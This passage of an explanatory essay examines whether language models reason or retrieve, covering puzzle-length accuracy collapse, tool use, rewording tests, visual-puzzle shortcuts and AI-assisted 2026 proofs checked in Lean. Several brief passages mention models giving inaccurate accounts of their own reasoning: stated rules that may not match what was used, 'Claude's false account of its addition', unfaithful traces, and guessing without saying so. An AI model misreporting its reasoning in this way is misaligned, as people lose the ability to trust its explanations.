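The study used models from early 2025, but something similar happened with GPT-5. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels of difficulty. On Mosaic puzzles, GPT-5 solved four of five at the third level, using about 22,000 tokens each. At the hardest level it solved none and used about 9,000. But on some other kinds of puzzle, it used more tokens at the hardest level and still failed.

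Results are more favourable on Blocks World, one of Apple's puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro's traces grew in proportion to the length of the plan. The model listed the blocks in the way of each one it needed, then dealt with them in order, as a sound method would. It also still performed well when the researchers disguised the problems, whereas GPT-4's accuracy had fallen sharply in the similar test by Kambhampati's group.

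### Have newer models fixed the problem?

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and reflected a quirk in the training of older models. He said models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue". He cited no test, but said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

Utsho and colleagues tested slightly older models, such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. They report that accuracy still dropped suddenly, often by more than 50%, once a puzzle passed a certain size.

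Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested newer models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, on a different task. A hidden rule turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The rule has many terms, each with its own switch. A term whose switch is on contributes a 1 if three particular inputs are all 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of terms contribute. The model gets the first terms of the rule and 32 example rows with their outputs. To find the next term, it has to:

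1. work out what the known terms contribute to each row;
2. cancel that contribution from the output;
3. find which three inputs explain what is left.

There are 220 possible sets of three inputs, so a guess is right less than 0.5% of the time. Both models used high reasoning effort:

| Known terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Opus 4.8 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
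| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The method is the same in every row of the table, but it takes more work when there are more known terms. About half the switches are on in each example, so 15 known terms require about 240 small checks and 127 require about 2,000. A model that got each check right 99.9% of the time would complete all 2,000 without a mistake about 13% of the time. Occasional mistakes could therefore account for much of the collapse.

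The code results here are more revealing than the 15-disk program. The researchers generated the rules at random, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers, and the task is far less familiar than Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tool use is informative when no ready-made program exists and the model has to work one out. By that standard, both models understood the method but couldn't carry it out reliably in their traces.

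Koplow and colleagues found the same gap in two smaller Qwen models. After a model had solved one step by writing and running a program, they turned off code execution and gave it the next step. The successful program was still in the input, and the model could revise its answer three times, but accuracy stayed at chance. This resembles Apple's finding that supplying the procedure didn't help.

Koplow and colleagues didn't use Apple's own puzzles, so Bubeck may well be right about those. But if "this issue" means losing accuracy when a known method takes many exact steps, models newer than GPT-5.5 still have it when they work without tools.

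### The same problem in different words

Changing the wording of a problem tests a model's method without making the solution longer. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 grade-school maths problems into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, so they could change the names and numbers. They reported that models scored lower on the altered problems, and that adding one clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. For example, a question about the total price of 12 apples might mention that three of them are green.

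Later studies weaken these results. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the analysis with stricter statistics. For five models, the effect of changing names and numbers disappeared with every prompt tested. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the original effect is doubtful even for small models. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which used the same 100 problems, stronger models mostly handled changes of wording and format, and only the small GPT-4o mini did much worse when the text contained distractions.

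Writing code helps a lot with long calculations, but not with altered problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method in which the model writes a program was the least robust to changed names and numbers. Running a program prevents arithmetic errors, but it doesn't correct the model's misreading of a problem.

Rewording can still affect stronger models when the problem is very long. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models shuffled lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked which of two people was in front. In a second version, they reworded some statements, as in "Bob is behind Amy", and reshuffled the list without changing the correct answer.

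With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 77% of the original versions and 83% of the reworded ones. With medium or high reasoning effort, it was almost perfect on both for lines of up to 1,024 people. Writing a reasoning trace therefore made the model more accurate and more consistent, as one would expect if the trace helped it apply a method.

With 2,048 people in the line and high effort, GPT-5.4 got 94% of the original versions right but only 65% of the reworded ones. Jiang and Zhai caution that they also changed the presentation at this size, so length may not be the only cause. The drop is striking because the question was always about the two ends of the line. If Amy is at one end, a single statement about her and her neighbour shows whether she is first or last, and the model could ignore everyone else.

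Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, left multiple-choice questions unchanged but replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80?" and the options are 10, 14, 16 and "None of the other answers". A model that works out 12 will choose the last option because 12 isn't listed, while a model that picks whichever option seems to fit the question best may choose 14.

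Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93% across 16 models, and several large ones scored below chance. The drops were much smaller for recent models trained specifically to reason, while a model's size was a poor predictor of its drop. The researchers see the change as a way to block recall, but it does so only partly, because someone who simply remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia can also see that it isn't among the options. Some of the drop may also have occurred because models had learned that "none of the others" is usually wrong in exams. The study appeared in January 2026, so it can't show how this year's models would do, but its results suggest that training models to reason has reduced the problem but not removed it.

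### Shortcuts in visual puzzles

A model can also pass a test of a general idea by using a narrower rule that happens to give the same answers. Melanie Mitchell's group studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles about simple concepts such as "top and bottom" or "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people got 91% right and GPT-4 got 25%.

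Reasoning models have since done much better on such puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined whether o3 and similar models had found the ideas the puzzles were meant to test. The researchers asked for the rule behind each answer and varied the reasoning effort, the grid format and whether the models could run code. Correct answers often came with rules based on surface features.

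One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. A person who understands this rule can apply it to objects of any size, shape or colour. If the top and bottom objects are also the smallest in every example, a model that removes the two smallest objects will get full marks, but it will fail when a large object is at the top.

A model may not have used the rule it states, as Claude's false account of its addition showed. It could have the right idea and describe it badly, or describe well an idea it didn't use. New puzzles in which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers would be a better test. The study is too old to show whether current models take the same shortcuts, but it does show that a high score on a test of abstraction needn't mean that a model has found the abstraction.

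### What a failure proves

Most people would make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't reason. Jiang and Zhai borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. A speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar of the language. Similarly, a model may have learned a method but fail to carry it out.

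The comparison with people is limited because people make slips when they are tired, bored or can't hold enough in their heads, whereas a model doesn't get tired and its earlier steps are still in its input. People can also usually tell when they have started guessing, and they can say so. A model that starts guessing without saying so is less trustworthy than a person who gives up, even if both get the same score.

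We can therefore learn more from the pattern of a model's mistakes than from the fact that it failed. If mistakes are rare, scattered and no more common per step on larger problems, the model probably has a method and sometimes slips. If they start earlier on larger problems, or depend on the wording, it may be relying on something narrower. The models Apple tested showed the second pattern on Tower of Hanoi. The results of Koplow and colleagues fit the first pattern better, since the newer models could write the method as a program, though the researchers didn't record where the models' own calculations went wrong.

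Failing on a long problem shows that a model doesn't apply the method reliably at every length, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on a model that can't run code. The failure doesn't mean that the model solved the short problems by retrieval. The new mathematical proofs show that a model can be weak at long, exact calculation and still do well on problems that are difficult because they need ideas.

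Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that Apple's puzzles had exposed the inference horizon. If newer models do better on larger puzzles, they may have learned a method or may only have seen longer examples. To tell which, researchers need to know which lengths were in the training data, and companies don't publish this for their best models. Yuan and colleagues knew the lengths in their experiment with text functions. Their model had learned something that worked on chains longer than any in its training, but much less reliably with each added step.

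## What new mathematical proofs show about reasoning

Open problems are the clearest test of whether a model is recalling an answer, because a solution that nobody has found can't be in any training text. But some problems thought to be open have already been solved. In 2025, Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians then pointed out that the model had reproduced solutions already in the literature, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* recounts. Four results from 2026 are much safer evidence, because specialists had worked on these problems for decades and would have known of a solution.

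### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. In a large grid with whole-number coordinates, most points have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those 12 points one unit away. Most points have even more neighbours at some larger distances, and rescaling by the best distance gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

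The model that Bubeck and Kambhampati discussed with Quanta Magazine disproved this conjecture in May 2026. For infinitely many values of n, its proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) explains that Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, and that the model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create many more differences of length one. The proof uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well, but their link to points in a plane was a surprise.

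People contributed little to the discovery itself. OpenAI's staff gave the model a collection of Erdős problems. The company describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added software for searching through proof strategies. The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians then verified and shortened the proof. Recall is an especially poor explanation here because most mathematicians believed Erdős was right, so a model that relied on what people had written about the problem would have tried to prove the conjecture.

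### A map with no way back

Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X in July 2026 that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, F(x, y) = (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space near each point, and for F it is 1 everywhere. Whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has an inverse near each point. The conjecture was that such a map must also have a polynomial inverse that works everywhere. F has one, (u − v², v), which takes (5, 2) back to (1, 2). A counterexample would be a map whose determinant is a nonzero constant but which has no such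 inverse, perhaps because it sends two different points to the same place.

Terence Tao noted in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A polynomial in three variables with degree up to 4 has 35 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 105. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3¹⁰⁵, or about 10⁵⁰, maps to try by brute force.

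A search could be far smaller if it were guided by some idea of the answer's shape. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that a few simple properties explain which terms appear in the counterexample, though not their coefficients. The counterexample came without any explanation, and this analysis was done afterwards.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs, to check the map that is the counterexample. Others checked it in Lean on the day of the announcement. It is harder to say who found the key step. According to the paper, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

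The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude soon afterwards what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open. We would expect this reply if the counterexample wasn't in Claude's training data, but a model's denial is only weak evidence of that.

### Unique games

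The unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about satisfying many rules at once. The rules apply to a connected network in which every point needs a colour from a fixed list. Each link has a rule that, for any colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, you can easily find it by picking a colour for one point and following the links, starting again with the next colour if that fails. If the best colouring satisfies only 99% of the rules, following the links soon gives you wrong colours. The conjecture implies that, with a long enough list of colours, no fast method is then guaranteed to satisfy even 1% of the rules, unless P = NP, which few experts believe.

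OpenAI published a proof on October 6, 2026, among 372 groups of results from an internal model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages sent that night by Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a value as a long string so that testing a few positions can reveal whether the string is legitimate. Researchers had relied on standard codes such as the "long code" and the "short code", and Moshkovitz recognized neither in the proof.

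These were first impressions, and the code may turn out to combine known components. But a specialist who knows the usual components is well placed to recognize them. Of the four results, this is the best evidence that a model produced a component of its own as well as a new use for existing ones.

Three researchers at MIT had meanwhile proved a weaker, related result. *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that they posted it on September 14, three days after one of them, Dor Minzer, heard rumours of OpenAI's proof. If the rumours were accurate, the model can't have taken its proof from their paper.

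The model's exposition was much worse than its mathematics. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and its citations often irrelevant. A formal version in Lean confirms that the proof is correct, but Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently nobody had understood it yet.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a certain smooth estimate by much more than the square root of x. Alpöge released a proof he found with Claude on November 20, 2026.

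A person contributed more here than to the unit distance proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge writes that he first had the idea of combining two methods in a simplified setting, then steered the work to the matching situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Alpöge gives an example of what Claude added. The proof adapts an argument that Stepanov used for a related problem, which relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X of them for a sum of length X, which Alpöge expects will astonish other mathematicians. The work also drew on a result by an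 OpenAI model that OpenAI had announced on October 6.

Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to settle the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new result about the zeta function. Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference, but a stronger model or the newly published result may have done so instead.

### What a checked proof settles

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so an accepted proof is valid regardless of where its steps came from.

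People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right thing. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions, all of which the proof meets:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
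3. The theorem at the end is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it, and two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. This check matters because Lean lets users add axioms, so someone could carelessly or dishonestly assume what they claim to prove.

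A valid proof doesn't imply a valid or faithful trace, because the checker examines only the proof. A model may follow a dozen false leads before writing a clean proof, as people do. The published records aren't enough to determine whether the traces were faithful. OpenAI released only a summary of the trace for the unit distance problem, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* contains ten more summaries for the October results.

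The Riemann proof has about 17 million lines, far more than any model could work out in its activations before writing a token. Claude must therefore have relied on much of its earlier text to write the later parts, whether or not that text accurately records its reasoning.

### Could recombination be enough?

These results refute the claim that language models only repeat solutions they have seen. Kambhampati's claim that they do approximate retrieval is harder to refute, because it allows for new combinations. Perhaps a model loosely recombines known techniques and nearly always gets it wrong, and a checker discards the failures.

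Whether this could produce a long proof depends on how good the combinations are. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, the model picks a useful step with probability p each time, and a checker looks only at the finished attempt. The average number of attempts needed is 1/p⁵⁰:

| Chance of a useful step | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁵⁰ |
| 50% | about 10¹⁵ |
| 80% | about 70,000 |
| 90% | about 190 |
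| 95% | 13 |

A checker can therefore turn a fairly reliable model into one that solves hard problems, but it can't do this for a model that combines techniques almost at random. OpenAI states that the average result in its October release used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This figure may leave out failed attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems to get its 372 groups of results. Neither number is consistent with trillions of attempts per problem, so the model must often have chosen useful steps on problems that nobody could have shown it how to solve.

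Choosing a useful next step is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning. Even if we call this process retrieval, it has to find the relevant theorem in a distant field and adapt it correctly, many times in a row, and it is hard to say what a mathematician's trained intuition does beyond that.

Mathematicians also recombine existing ideas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes an interview in which Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The unit distance proof makes a new connection of this kind. If that counts as mere recombination, then so do many of the results for which people win prizes.

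One difference is that mathematicians can usually explain why their idea works. Thomas Bloom, who helped explain the unit distance proof, asks whether an AI-generated proof has taught people something new about the problem, and for that proof his answer was a moderate yes. The Riemann proof is further from being explained. Rubinstein's 265-page working draft of a guide for human readers still bases the main inequality on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. By November 25, though, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the formal proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. Most of the original text evidently wasn't essential to the argument, and explanations may follow. Explaining a proof poorly makes a model a worse teacher, but it doesn't show that the model looked the answer up.

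### Model alone, or model with a checker

Some of the credit may belong to a larger system that includes both the model and Lean, the proof checker. If Lean only checks a finished proof, it contributes nothing to the discovery. But it can also run during the search and report which steps fail, so that the model can repair them. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in two rival projects on another famous problem, about the flow of fluids, but Lean could have been used in either way.

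When Lean runs during the search, the multiplication in the table no longer fully applies, because the model can retry a step as soon as Lean rejects it, without restarting the whole proof. But Lean detects only invalid steps. It accepts adding 1 to both sides of an equation, for example, which is always valid but usually useless. The model or a person still has to choose steps that lead toward a proof.

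Kambhampati's account easily explains a proof found this way, because a separate program rejects the bad steps. The unit distance proof is harder for him to explain, because the model had no such program and people checked the proof only after it was complete. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a similar case, in which the decisive help OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received was an instruction not to give up.

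At the other extreme, the Riemann proof's 17 million lines won't fit into a single trace, so Claude presumably wrote it over many separate runs, perhaps with many copies working at once, and people or software passed results between them. The proof shows that this whole arrangement, including Alpöge, could solve the problem. Crediting one run of the model with all of it would be a mistake, like crediting one member of a research group with everything the group had done.

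Checking also catches errors that a model leaves in. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and patched 14 more, according to Huxiu. Not all of the manuscripts had formal versions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### Old techniques and chosen problems

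Some of the year's AI-assisted mathematics used only existing methods. Quanta Magazine's November 2026 report *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* describes a contest over elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. You can construct new fractional solutions from known ones, and a curve's rank is the number of independent solutions you need to start with. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

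This result fits the retrieval view better than the unique games proof does, because the method already existed and the AI helped to apply it further. But a human team that broke the record with Elkies's technique would still have been reasoning. The example mainly shows that a new result doesn't always contain a new idea, so each case has to be examined separately.

Selection is another reason for caution, because if a company tries thousands of problems and announces the successes, those may be the problems that happen to suit its model. Erdős problems are short, precise and numerous, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that AI's greatest mathematical successes up to that point were on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has a good reply in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis was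 not chosen after a model had found it easy, since it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

### Where nobody can check

Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That includes much of programming but leaves out most decisions in law, politics and everyday life. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

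In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to "Move 37", an unexpected move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The comparison leaves open whether skill at proofs carries over to other fields. AlphaGo played Go brilliantly but could do nothing else. A language model uses the same weights to write a proof and to plan a wedding, and OpenAI argues that a model able to keep a long argument coherent in mathematics should also be useful in biology and medicine. But using the same weights doesn't guarantee that the skill will transfer. Training strengthens whatever habits earn rewards, and in mathematics these could include habits that work only where definitions are exact and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim.

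Successes in mathematics also hide how often models fail, which would matter more in other fields. A mathematician can ignore a model's failures, such as GPT-5.5's proofs of false theorems, because a proof checker such as Lean finds them easily. A lawyer or doctor would have no such checker to pick out the correct answers if a model succeeded only one time in ten, roughly OpenAI's rate on its 4,000 problems.

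Researchers could test whether reasoning transfers beyond mathematics by using questions whose answers will only be known later, such as the outcome of a drug trial or a court case. A model would have to give its prediction and reasons before anyone knew the result, so its training text couldn't contain the answer. A good record on such questions would be better evidence of general reasoning than another theorem. But it would take years to collect, since each trial or case gives only one result, while a proof checker can check thousands of proofs in a day.
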